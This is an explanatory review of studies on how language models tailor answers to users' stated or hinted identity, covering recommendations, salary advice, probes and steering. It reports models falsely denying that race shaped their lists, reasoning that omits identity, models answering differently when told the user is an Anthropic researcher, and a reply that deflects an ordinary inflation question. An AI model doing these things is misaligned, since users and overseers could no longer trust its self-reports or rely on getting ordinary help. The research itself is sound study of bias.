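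Sonnet's scores dropped partly because it sometimes replied in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although the prompts were in English and the label named no other language. The instruction was also more forceful than a biography, because it told the model to respond as if to a non-native speaker. GPT-4o's scores barely changed whichever label it received.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on 30 topics, posing as eight people who differed in age, gender and whether they were immigrants to the United States. Neither model refused anyone. This is weak evidence of progress, because they used the same version of GPT-4 as Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who had also found that it hardly ever refused. They also did not vary education or fluency, which mattered most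 in the earlier study.

The researchers found some differences in tone. GPT-4 used words such as "might" and "could" more often with younger men than with older American-born women, but the gap was at most about half a word in a 150-word answer. The researchers made 112 comparisons of hedging and sentiment between pairs of identities, so chance alone would produce five or six p-values below 0.05 on average. Only three of the largest differences, which they list, have p-values that low. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either model changed its tone for immigrants.

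A larger and more recent test found that models still reply better to more fluent English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests in Chinese for help with writing and had a model translate them into English at different levels of proficiency. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. Each one-level improvement on a four-level scale, in an aspect such as content or spelling and punctuation, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Going from the lowest level to the highest in one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Using a model ten times as large added about 0.21 points.

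These effects are modest, and another language model scored the replies, with scores that agreed only moderately with human ratings. Some of the gap may also arise because prompts that score low on content develop their ideas less fully, and so contain less information. But the result is consistent with a real disadvantage for people who write weak English, even if they never mention where they come from.

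None of these studies repeats the biography test on the leading models of late 2026. The gap was small in GPT-4 but large in Claude 3 Opus, and it is unknown whether Claude 3 Opus's successors still have it.

### When simpler wording helps

Alexei says that his English is "not fancy", so short sentences and common words might well suit him. When he asked what to call a diagram that shows values by the height of rectangles, Claude correctly told him that it was a bar graph and explained the other options. When asked how the water cycle ends, Claude correctly explained that it never does and described evaporation, condensation and precipitation.

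Claude's replies also imitated broken English, leaving out articles and verbs, and the bar graph answer added a Russian "da". This doesn't make the explanation easier for a learner, who could follow a short sentence in correct English at least as well. In the reply about inflation, Claude could have said in one plain sentence that no investment is guaranteed to beat inflation. Instead, it told the user that the subject was beyond it and that he should ask somebody else.

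The scoring in this experiment misses much of this distinction, because the bar graph reply counts as correct whether it is courteous or mocking. The researchers also didn't test whether people with limited English understood one version better than another. Simplifying an answer helps if the reader gets the same information with less effort, and the user should be able to ask for more detail.

Matching the user's style is more clearly harmful when the user wants help with writing. Zhou and colleagues found that the models mostly did not copy spelling mistakes, but replies to prompts that were less organised or used a narrower vocabulary had the same weaknesses. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent writer making the same request.

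## Recommendations when identity is stated or only hinted at

Advice on where to study or live is harder to judge than an answer to a science question from Alexei or Jimmy, because many answers are reasonable and the best one may depend on who is asking. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, and compared the recommendations for users who stated their race with those for users who only hinted at it. The version published in 2025 uses answers collected that February from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

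### Three ways of revealing race

The university requests came from invented American high-school students, who gave their grades, test scores and preferences and asked for five suggestions. The neighbourhood requests came from invented graduates who were moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago and gave their monthly budget and usual means of transport. The researchers sampled 8,600 requests of each kind for each model, about 120,000 in total.

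The users were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Some stated their race in a final sentence, such as "Keep in mind that I am Black." Others revealed it through a few phrases in dialect, or through an "associated entity", such as a sport, club, job or hobby that people link with one group.

To choose the entities, the researchers asked each model for ten that were "uniquely and stereotypically associated" with a group. They then removed any that the model had listed for several groups or that named the group outright. The test therefore used hints that the models already connected with race, so the details people mention in ordinary conversation may have less effect.

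For each recommended place, the researchers looked up the share of students or residents who belonged to the user's racial group. They averaged these shares over the list:

$$\text{Mean share}(R,g)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\text{people of group } g \text{ in } r}{\text{all people in } r}$$

Here $R$ is the list of recommendations and $g$ is the group. If a model recommends five neighbourhoods to a Black user, and they are 10, 10, 20, 30 and 80 per cent Black, the mean share is 30 per cent. The measure doesn't show whether the neighbourhoods suit the user.

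### How far the lists moved

The table gives the mean share of the user's own group, in per cent, in GPT-4o's recommendations.

| Request | White users | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, no cue | 77.6 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| Universities, dialect | 78.0 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| Universities, associated entity | 80.3 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 4.3 |
| Universities, race stated | 79.7 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 7.9 |
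| Neighbourhoods, no cue | 39.2 | 12.5 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Neighbourhoods, dialect | 38.1 | 12.5 | 35.7 | 10.4 |
| Neighbourhoods, associated entity | 41.0 | 19.7 | 41.6 | 14.3 |
| Neighbourhoods, race stated | 39.2 | 34.1 | 47.1 | 15.2 |

When Black users stated their race, GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods where the share of Black residents was nearly three times as high as when users gave no cue. Writing in dialect had almost no effect, and mentioning an entity associated with Black people had about a third of the effect of stating race. For Asian users looking for a neighbourhood, mentioning an associated entity had most of the effect of stating their race.

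Some models responded more strongly. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Black share of the recommended neighbourhoods was 11 per cent with no cue, 31 per cent when users mentioned an entity associated with Black people, and 45 per cent when users said they were Black. Dialect had little effect on any of the seven models, but the test changed only a few phrases, and heavier dialect might have had a larger effect.

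Some of the hints' effect may be legitimate. The neighbourhood template included an amenity that the user wanted to live near. If that amenity is most common in areas where one group lives, a model that recommends those areas is doing what the user asked, whether or not it also infers the user's race.

White users' lists hardly changed when they stated their race, and Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models treat white users as the default. But the researchers also ran the neighbourhood test with the models replying in ordinary sentences instead of a fixed data format. The white share of GPT-4o's recommendations then rose from 41 to 59 per cent when users said they were white, and four other models showed increases of more than ten points. The main test may therefore overstate how similar the answers given when no race is stated are to those given to white users.

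Stating one's race could also severely limit which neighbourhoods a model recommended. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Black user might well want a neighbourhood with many Black residents, but Llama's recommendations left out the neighbourhoods where most of those residents live.

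The researchers also looked for words that were unusually common in the explanations for each group. When only the dialect differed, Hispanic students heard more about "lenient" admissions and Black students about opportunities to work. When race was stated, "stem-focused" was typical for Asian students and "agricultural" for Black students. These lists are weak evidence because some words will always rank highest, even by chance. "Agricultural" may also come from the full name of North Carolina A&T, a historically Black university in Greensboro, since the city's name appears in the same list.

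Hints that come up over several turns of a conversation can have similar effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and finds that the shift in recommendations goes along with a measurable change inside the model.

### Asking whether race had mattered

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to the question "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models usually answered yes when non-white users had stated their race, but at most 7.7 per cent of the time when users had only hinted at it. They almost never answered yes to white users, even those who had asked them to keep their race in mind.

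If the "no" answers were correct, the lists before them should resemble the baseline. For Black users, the neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended before answering no were 17.8 per cent Black on average, compared with 11.3 per cent in the baseline and 46.8 per cent when it answered yes. The researchers report significant bias for non-white users in the recommendations every model gave before answering no. Some gaps were tiny, though. GPT-4o mini's university lists for Black users averaged 11.18 per cent before a "no" and 11.17 per cent in the baseline.

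This denial need not involve any intent to hide something, although the researchers call it obfuscation. A model has no record of its reasons to look up, so it generates the "no" from the text of the conversation, just as it generated the list. Whether race mattered depends on what the list would have been without the cue. The conversation doesn't contain that other list, so a user can't rely on the denial.

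Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit the user's identity too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three decision tasks, including hiring, and found that gender and race influenced decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Even when the reasoning mentions identity, the final answer may not. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested programming help and found that references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in final answers than in the reasoning.

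### When a statement is a request

The argument for tailoring is strongest when users state their identity in the request itself. A student who asks for five universities and adds "Keep in mind that I am Black" probably wants that to affect the answer. The student may want to hear about historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded to educate Black Americans. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that if a model ignores the sentence, the student misses out on a service that people closer to the model's defaults get without asking.

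This justifies putting some historically Black universities on the list but not filling it with them, because the student has also given grades, a budget and other preferences. It is also often unclear what adjustment the user wants. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) found that models consistently gave more cautious advice to users who disclosed that they were autistic. Someone who mentions autism when asking about an office party may want help coping with the noise rather than advice to stay at home.

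A stored profile is weaker evidence that a user wants a tailored answer. If she told a chatbot her religion months ago to get recipes for a fast, she hasn't asked for her religion to influence its advice on where to live.

### When the user has only given a hint

Kantharuban and colleagues also describe a student who mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. If a model guesses from this that the student is Black, it may be wrong, and a list of recommendations based on that guess would be a mistake. Even if the guess is right, the student didn't ask for race to count and can't see that it did, because the list looks like ordinary advice based on grades and budget. The list still steers the student towards what the model associates with Black students in general. For housing, the researchers point to the history of redlining, which denied members of minority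 groups homes and services outside certain areas of American cities.

A defender of tailoring could reply that group averages are useful when a model knows little else. If most students who mention this kind of volunteering would like to hear about historically Black universities, including those universities helps more people than it harms. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, consider a similar defence of advising women to ask for flexible working hours. They argue that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They add that people's preferences partly reflect the options they have had, so advice based on past choices can help keep those options unequal.

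Their answer explains why the practice can be unfair, but it doesn't show that the advice is less useful on average. Its usefulness depends partly on what the tailored suggestions replace. If one of five suggestions is a historically Black university, a student who isn't interested in attending one loses little, but if all five are, that student gets no useful suggestions.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this displacement. The researchers combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice, collected about 20 suggestions for each request, and identified which ones would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 gave 87 per cent of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34 per cent with one. The suggestions that it and the other models left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, and the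 researchers found that these omissions amplified social stereotypes. But the profiles also contained users' preferences and emotional state, so demographic attributes explain only part of the drop. Users may also prefer a few well-chosen suggestions to a long list.

One way to settle the dispute is to tailor only when the user asks for it. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, adopt this rule for models that take speech as input, where a voice can reveal a person's age and gender even if they don't want it to. In their tests of eight models, stating the speaker's group in text improved personalisation when the user had requested it, but also increased stereotyping when the group was irrelevant, so the models evidently did not follow the rule on their own. Another drawback of the rule is that the American who asks what "color" a football is would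 have to mention their country to get the short answer.

### What disclosure would add

Kantharuban and colleagues propose that chatbots tell users when their identity has influenced a recommendation and let them decide whether it should. Suppose someone moving to Chicago mentions a hobby that a model associates with Mexican Americans, and the resulting list favours Hispanic neighbourhoods. If the reply includes the assumption that the user might want to live in one, the user can correct it and ask for another list, but otherwise the user has no reason to suspect that an assumption was made.

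The sentence has to be true, but when identity was only hinted at, the models in this study nearly always denied any influence. A chatbot could instead generate a second list with the hobby removed from the input and compare the two. This counterfactual test would need several attempts to avoid false alarms, because two lists can also differ by chance.

Disclosure also leaves the user with a narrow list until they ask for a new one. Having the model check itself first may not help much. When Wang, Wu and their co-authors told models to consider whether an answer needed the user's profile and past conversations, GPT-5.4 mini gave 45 per cent of the useful suggestions, up from 39 per cent, but it had given 87 per cent when it had no information about the user. Tools that let users see and change a model's assumptions might help more.

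### A salary question and a book request

A small, informal test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 from August 2026 suggests that newer models use their assumptions about users for some kinds of advice more than others. The models still relied on stereotypes when they wrote fiction. Given only a character's name, they wrote stories in which José earned about $42,000 a year and Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for each of them.

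In another part of the test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while the other mentioned double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, a difference of about 2 per cent. Asked afterwards to estimate their current incomes, it gave $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second, roughly a tenfold difference. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

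Requests about taste gave a different result. A cheerful request for a book, with a smiley and exclamation marks, was more likely to get romance and romantic comedies, while a plain one was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. The models also guessed that the cheerful writer was a woman. For travel advice, the models often suggested similar destinations, but they emphasized safety and wellness more for feminine-styled users, and adventure, surfing and nightlife more for masculine-styled users.

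The proposed explanation for this split is that training after the initial learning from text leaves the stereotypes in place but limits when they affect an answer. On this view, the models avoid using gender, race or class where that would look like discrimination, as in advice on pay or chest pain, but use their guesses about the user where that would look like personalisation.

The evidence for this is thin, because the test used few conversations and its results have other possible explanations. Smileys suggest a playful mood as well as a gender, so the model may have recommended romantic comedies to suit the mood. A fair salary depends mainly on the job, so there was little reason for the user's background to change it. The model estimated income only after giving salary advice, so the estimates may not reflect what it had assumed earlier. An estimate of $85,000 is high for someone who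 struggles to heat a flat, which suggests that the salary discussion raised it.

### Larger tests of the same split

In contrast, a much larger experiment by Born and colleagues found that all four models tested recommended higher salary targets for men. The researchers sent the models 80,000 queries about job candidates with the same qualifications, changing only the first name and pronouns. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594) and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915), with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. In a further 6,000 queries, where users stated their gender and asked openly for negotiation advice, the gap averaged $2,408.

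The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the candidates had said nothing about their families or preferences. These differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of how typical each item was of a caregiver or a breadwinner. Every candidate was either a man or a woman, so the experiment has no baseline to show whether the models lowered their advice for women or raised it for men.

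The two tests aren't directly comparable. The informal one varied social class in its salary question and used different models, and the pronouns in the larger one suggest that most of its queries described the candidate in the third person. But the gaps in the larger experiment were only 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, so small that a handful of conversations might not reveal them. Its results rule out any general claim that gender doesn't affect recent models' advice about pay.

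The evidence that identity affects suggestions on matters of taste is more consistent. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, gave models 25 films or songs that a real person had liked and asked for more. They then added one sentence stating the person's gender, age group or both. To account for models' ordinary sensitivity to wording, they also rephrased the original request in three ways without mentioning identity.

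They scored the change between two lists from 0, for identical lists, upwards, with changes near the top counting most. For films, rephrasing the request changed GPT-5.6 Terra's list by 0.50 on average, and the identity sentence changed it by 0.57. Most of the change would therefore have occurred with any new wording. To see whether the rest had a direction, the researchers calculated

$$s_u=\overline{\Delta\phi}(L_{\text{cue}},g)-\overline{\Delta\phi}(L_{\text{history}},g),$$

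where $\Delta\phi$ is how much more popular an item is in the user's group $g$ than among all users, and the bar means an average over the list. A positive $s_u$ means that the identity sentence moved the list towards the group's favourites. The average was positive for both films and songs in all three models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect was modest, at 0.055 to 0.068 on a scale where the most popular film in a group scores 1. It is nevertheless a clear case of the group's average competing with what the person has actually watched or listened to.

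Restaurant recommendations show how hard it can be to separate users' tastes from their wealth. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, sent nearly a million queries to five models, including GPT-6 Luna. In one part of the study, the models chose ten restaurants from the same 100 for users with different profiles. Their picks for the richest users cost more than twice as much per transaction as those for the poorest.

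That could be sensible, since richer people can afford to spend more. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same generous budget for everyone. Eight of the 13 significant differences between groups remained, and the richest users still got recommendations for restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest. Once users have stated a budget, their income is a poor reason to assume they prefer cheaper food.

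Meal suggestions are partly a matter of taste, but they also affect people's health. *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues) found that models suggested meals with significantly more of the nutrients that are harmful in excess when the user's name was typical of Black or Hispanic people or of men. A model that treats meal requests as only a matter of taste could give these users less healthy advice because of their names.

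## Stereotypical interests and the model's internal picture of the user

Changes in a meal plan or a list of neighbourhoods can show that a cue affected the answer, but not what happened inside the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and record its internal calculations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used three small open-weight models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, to test whether a model infers a user's demographic group from their interests, and whether those interests can override what the user has said about themselves.

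### A man who asks about clothing design

In one conversation with Gemma, the user begins with an introduction that the researchers wrote from a template, such as "Hello, I am a man." Six rounds of questions follow. In each round, a program randomly picks a category (food, drinks, hobbies or character traits) and inserts an item from it that people associate with women into a ready-made message. For example, the user might say that he is really into clothing design and ask for recommendations. Gemma replies, and the exchange stays in the context for the next round.

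The researchers test the model after the introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. They remove their test questions before the conversation continues, so the tests can't affect later replies. In this example, Gemma came to treat the user as a woman, although his introduction was still in the context.

The full experiment had 14,000 conversations and covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Only some users stated their group. Some talked about neutral things such as bread, water and watching films, while others talked about items associated with one group. In more than half the conversations, as in the one about clothing design, the user stated one identity but had interests associated with a different group.

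Most of the items came from 141 social science articles, and the character traits came from an existing test of bias. Some items are stereotypes and others are preferences that the articles report as real. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should remember a stated identity regardless of the user's interests, and should stay neutral if the user hasn't stated one. Such a model would sometimes miss a correct guess, but it wouldn't tell a man who sews that he is a woman.

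### Training and reading a linear probe

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe uses those numbers to predict something, in this case the user's group.

To train a probe for gender, the researchers gave the model an introduction such as "Hi, I'm a woman" or one without any such information, such as "Hi, how are you?" They added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations. The probe then learned a set of weights for each possible answer, including "no information". For activations $h$, its score for answer $c$ is

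$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the list of weights and $b_c$ is a constant. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

The researchers trained one probe for each attribute at each layer. By the middle of each model, the probes classified introductions held out from training with 100 per cent accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the introductions state the attribute and a search for words such as "woman" would work almost as well.

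In a more informative test later in the conversation, the researchers insert the same unfinished sentence, run the probes and average the results over the last five layers. The training introductions never mention miso soup, so if a probe classifies someone who likes it as Asian, the association must come from the model's activations.

### Surprisal, direct questions and indirect questions

The researchers also measured surprisal, which is high when the model considers a word unlikely. After the same unfinished sentence, the surprisal of a group $g$ is

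$$s(g) = -\log P(g \mid \text{conversation and unfinished sentence}).$$

They recorded which group's name had the lowest surprisal. If a model gives "female" a 10 per cent chance of coming next and "male" a 5 per cent chance, "female" has the lower surprisal even though neither word is likely. One group always has the lowest surprisal, so this measure cannot show when the model has no information about the user. After six neutral rounds, for example, "female" had the lowest surprisal in every one of Llama's conversations, while its probe predicted a woman in only 0.1 per cent of them.

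Users never see what probes and surprisal measure, so the researchers also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my gender?", and indirect ones in which the user's group might affect the answer. For gender, the indirect requests included a story about the user's favourite hobby and a social media bio with pronouns. The researchers then used a keyword search to record which groups each answer mentioned. Models often decline to answer direct questions about identity, so indirect questions may reveal assumptions that direct ones don't.

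### When the user has not stated a group

The table covers conversations in which users didn't state their group. It shows the percentage in which the probe predicted the group associated with the user's interests, and the percentage of indirect answers that mentioned only that group. In each cell, the first number is for neutral conversations and the second is for those with stereotypical interests, after six rounds.

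| Interests associated with | Gemma, probe | Gemma, indirect answers | Llama, probe | Llama, indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35.6 → 92.6 | 20.4 → 40.2 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 18.2 → 20.9 |
| Men | 60.6 → 71.9 | 19.8 → 34.6 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 7.7 → 8.2 |
| Asian people | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 24.6 | 2.1 → 25.8 |
| Black people | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 | 7.4 → 16.0 |
| Hispanic people | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.0 → 34.3 |
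| White people | 7.9 → 26.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.8 |

Stereotypical interests changed the probe's predictions for most groups, sometimes greatly. The predictions changed much less for OLMo, whose probe never predicted that a user with stereotypically Asian interests was Asian.

Almost none of this appeared in the answers to direct questions, which named the stereotyped group at most 2.4 per cent of the time for any model or group. A user who asked "What is my race?" would therefore have learned little about the model's assumptions. But after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama's story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" described Korean street food and K-pop.

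The probe's predictions don't reliably match the indirect answers either. Gemma's probe predicted that the user was Asian in nearly every conversation with stereotypically Asian interests, but only 0.2 per cent of Gemma's indirect answers mentioned Asian people. Llama's probe made that prediction in a quarter of these conversations, and about a quarter of Llama's indirect answers mentioned Asian people. The keyword search probably missed some of Gemma's tailoring, because it didn't count the stories in which Gemma named a fitting festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming a group.

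After six neutral rounds, Gemma's probe classified every user as a child, and Llama's probe did the same for about 90 per cent of users. Neutral topics such as bread and water are unlikely to suggest childhood so strongly. A probe trained only on introductions may be unreliable later in a conversation, so the increase from 7.4 to 98.8 per cent is more informative than the 98.8 per cent alone.

### When interests contradict a stated identity

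Stating an identity helped the models represent the user's group correctly, but not always reliably. When a user stated a group and then talked about neutral topics, probes on Llama still predicted the right group at least 91 per cent of the time after six rounds. For OLMo, accuracy fell to 67 per cent for age and 44 per cent for gender.

The next table shows which gender the probe predicted when users stated one gender but had interests associated with another. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of conversations in which the probe predicted the stated gender, and the second is the percentage in which it predicted the gender associated with the interests.

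| Stated gender | Interests associated with | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Men | 69.0 / 29.4 | 55.0 / 38.6 | 1.9 / 6.4 |
| Man | Women | 55.8 / 41.4 | 60.6 / 28.6 | 42.2 / 0.0 |
| Non-binary | Women | 37.1 / 59.8 | 89.3 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 0.0 |
| Non-binary | Men | 27.4 / 56.4 | 77.2 / 19.5 | 18.5 / 12.9 |

The man who liked clothing design belongs to the second row. When such men talked about neutral topics instead, Gemma's probe classified 99.8 per cent of them correctly. Llama's probe predicted the gender suggested by the interests in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations, and Gemma's did so in up to 59.8 per cent. OLMo's probe more often stopped predicting the stated gender without predicting the one suggested by the interests.

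Users would notice much less of this. When a man had stereotypically female interests, 8.6 per cent of Gemma's indirect answers referred only to women, compared with 0.6 per cent when his interests were neutral. For non-binary users with stereotypically female interests, the figure was 26.3 per cent, so they were the most likely to get an answer that contradicted their stated gender.

Race had a different effect on Gemma's answers. Gemma correctly named the race of Black users in 72 per cent of answers to the direct question when their interests were neutral, but in 26 per cent when their interests were stereotypically Asian. It never told these users that they were Asian. The stereotype seems only to have made Gemma less likely to repeat the race they had stated.

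The probe's predictions and the model's answers differed even more clearly for Llama. The probe classified 54 per cent of white users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, but when these users asked "What is my race?", Llama answered correctly every time. The introduction was still in Llama's context, and the model could evidently use it regardless of what the probe predicted.

### What a probe can't show

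A model may represent the difference between two groups of users and still answer them the same way, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

The information might also be about the conversation rather than the user. Six questions about Japanese food could leave a strong trace of "Asian" in the activations because the food is Asian. If Llama then describes an Asian festival, it may have inferred that the user is Asian, or it may just be continuing the theme. The unfinished sentence makes this harder to settle because it prompts the model to fill in the user's race. The model might not infer race when it answers an ordinary question about dinner.

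*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a classifier that sees only the text. It applies this comparison to the probes behind TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users a chatbot's guesses about them. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that only counted short sequences of words or characters reached 0.92 to 0.98. The synthetic conversations contained such strong hints about the user's attributes that high probe accuracy couldn't show whether the model represented those attributes.

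Neplenbroek and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they trained their probes only on introductions. A word counter trained on those introductions would not learn to connect miso soup with Asian people. The probe results are therefore good evidence that the models link interests to groups, but weaker evidence that the models apply those links to the user.

### Steering the model towards a stated identity

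One way to test whether a direction in the activations matters is to change it and see whether the answers change too. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the probe's weights for the group they wanted and added them to the activations in ten of the later layers:

$$h' = h + N w_c.$$

$N$ sets the strength. It was 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller than Llama's.

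Steering worked well when users had stated their group. For men with stereotypically female interests, "male" had the lowest surprisal in 51 per cent of Gemma's conversations before steering and in all of them afterwards. The share of Gemma's indirect answers that referred only to men rose from 46 to 81 per cent. For non-binary users with such interests, the corresponding share rose more, from 31 to 76 per cent.

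The man who liked clothing design got a story about "Michael", who grows tomatoes and experiments with varieties of courgette. Steering had restored his gender, but clothing design does not appear in the story. At other steering strengths, Gemma wrote about woodwork, painting and a model railway station. These examples are fragments of at most 100 tokens and may not represent the whole method, but they illustrate a weakness in the researchers' measure of success. A story counts as correct if it is about a man, even if it replaces the user's own hobby with one more typical of men.

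Too much steering also damages the text. At a strength of 500, Gemma described a man in an armchair called his "working son", and in the last example it repeated phrases about becoming a successful son.

When users hadn't stated a group, the researchers steered the models towards "no information", but this mostly failed. The share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned the stereotyped group rose from 26 to 32 per cent for Asian interests and from 34 to 42 per cent for Hispanic ones. The share of OLMo's answers about Black people rose from 33 to 44 per cent. Gemma's gendered answers became five to seven percentage points less common.

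A likely reason is that "no information" isn't the opposite of "Asian". The probe learned to recognise introductions such as "Hi, how are you?", which don't describe the user. Adding the weights for such greetings doesn't remove whatever the mention of miso soup contributed to the activations. It may also be hard to make a model assume nothing about a user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average user representation in three small models corresponded to a middle-income European man, though with low confidence.

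Their study also shows how hard it is to change a model's belief about one attribute of a user without changing others. They trained a method to find directions that would change these beliefs, as measured by multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the intended answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary steering. But on average it also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. A company that used such a method to correct a model's belief about a user's gender might therefore also change its assumptions about the user's income or education.

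### Evidence that the representation affects answers

Steering shows that a direction can affect answers when researchers push the model's activations along it, but not that the same direction causes the tailoring in ordinary conversation. To test that, researchers have to trace the effect of a cue through the activations to the answer.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to measure how a user's attributes changed a model's internal representation of the user, and how changes in that representation affected the model's behaviour. They report that several open-weight chatbots have a "User Model", a set of directions in the internal representation that correspond to gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. They presented the study as a poster at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, not in the main conference. In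 the abstract, they write that the analysis "suggests" a causal role, but on the poster they state more firmly that the User Model is causal in all the models tested.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* offers more detailed evidence from film recommendations by five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It compares 50 pairs of conversations for each group. One conversation in each pair contains cues such as foods and hobbies, and the other has neutral replacements. The correlation between the change in activations and the change in recommendations was highest, at 0.87, for Llama with Asian cues. Cues associated with white people didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, which fits the small effect of such interests on Llama in Neplenbroek and colleagues' test.

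The researchers then suppressed the direction associated with a cue:

$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h)v.$$

The unit vector $v$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A strength of 1 exactly removes the component of the activations along $v$. In Qwen3-8B, a strength of 5 reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by about 13 percentage points in conversations with cues about both race and age. Suppressing a random direction had almost no effect, so the reduction wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

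But a strength of 5 reverses the direction and makes it four times as large instead of just removing it, so part of the reduction may come from pushing the model the other way. The method also sometimes weakened the effect of the other cue, such as age. Even so, it usually changed the recommendations more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. That instruction sometimes moved Mistral 7B's recommendations towards the stereotype.

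This is the best evidence here that activations linked to cues affect the answer. It doesn't establish whether the model has inferred anything about the user, and the researchers don't claim that it has. A conversation about Kwanzaa might lead to films about Black families because of the topic alone. The user may find the narrower list equally unwelcome either way, but the remedy differs, because correcting a wrong guess about race would do little if the model was only responding to the topic.

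### Larger models

There is less evidence about larger models, partly because companies don't let outsiders inspect the activations of the strongest ones. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but to predict what users want, such as emotional support, rather than their demographics. The researchers warn that the directions they found may reflect wording that tends to accompany those wishes.

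In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied behaviour instead. They told 24 models that the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and compared the results with those for ordinary names. Twenty-two of the models gave her lower estimates of how likely they were to follow through on their own decisions, and 16 of these decreases were statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its written reasoning, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

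The test concerned a well-known person the models could recognise, so it provides little evidence about group stereotypes. But the result fits the earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit the user's identity even when that identity affects the answer.

### From templates to ordinary conversations

The conversations in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment are unusually stereotypical. A real man who likes clothing design might also ask about football, a tax form and a broken boiler, whereas the simulated man raises six topics in a row that people associate with women. The stereotypes are also largely American, and a model might respond differently to those from other countries.

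Holmov and colleagues tested whether this kind of probe works on more natural text. They built a similar probe using ordinary requests with explicit cues added, and it scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, where 1 is perfect. When they used it on real conversations to predict how the model would answer multiple-choice questions about the user, its score fell to between 0.39 and 0.43. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that task, so the activations contained relevant information that the original kind of probe had missed.

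Those scores measure agreement with the model's own guesses, which may be wrong. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with what real users had reported about themselves and found that models could infer most attributes only weakly.

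## High-stakes advice after real conversations

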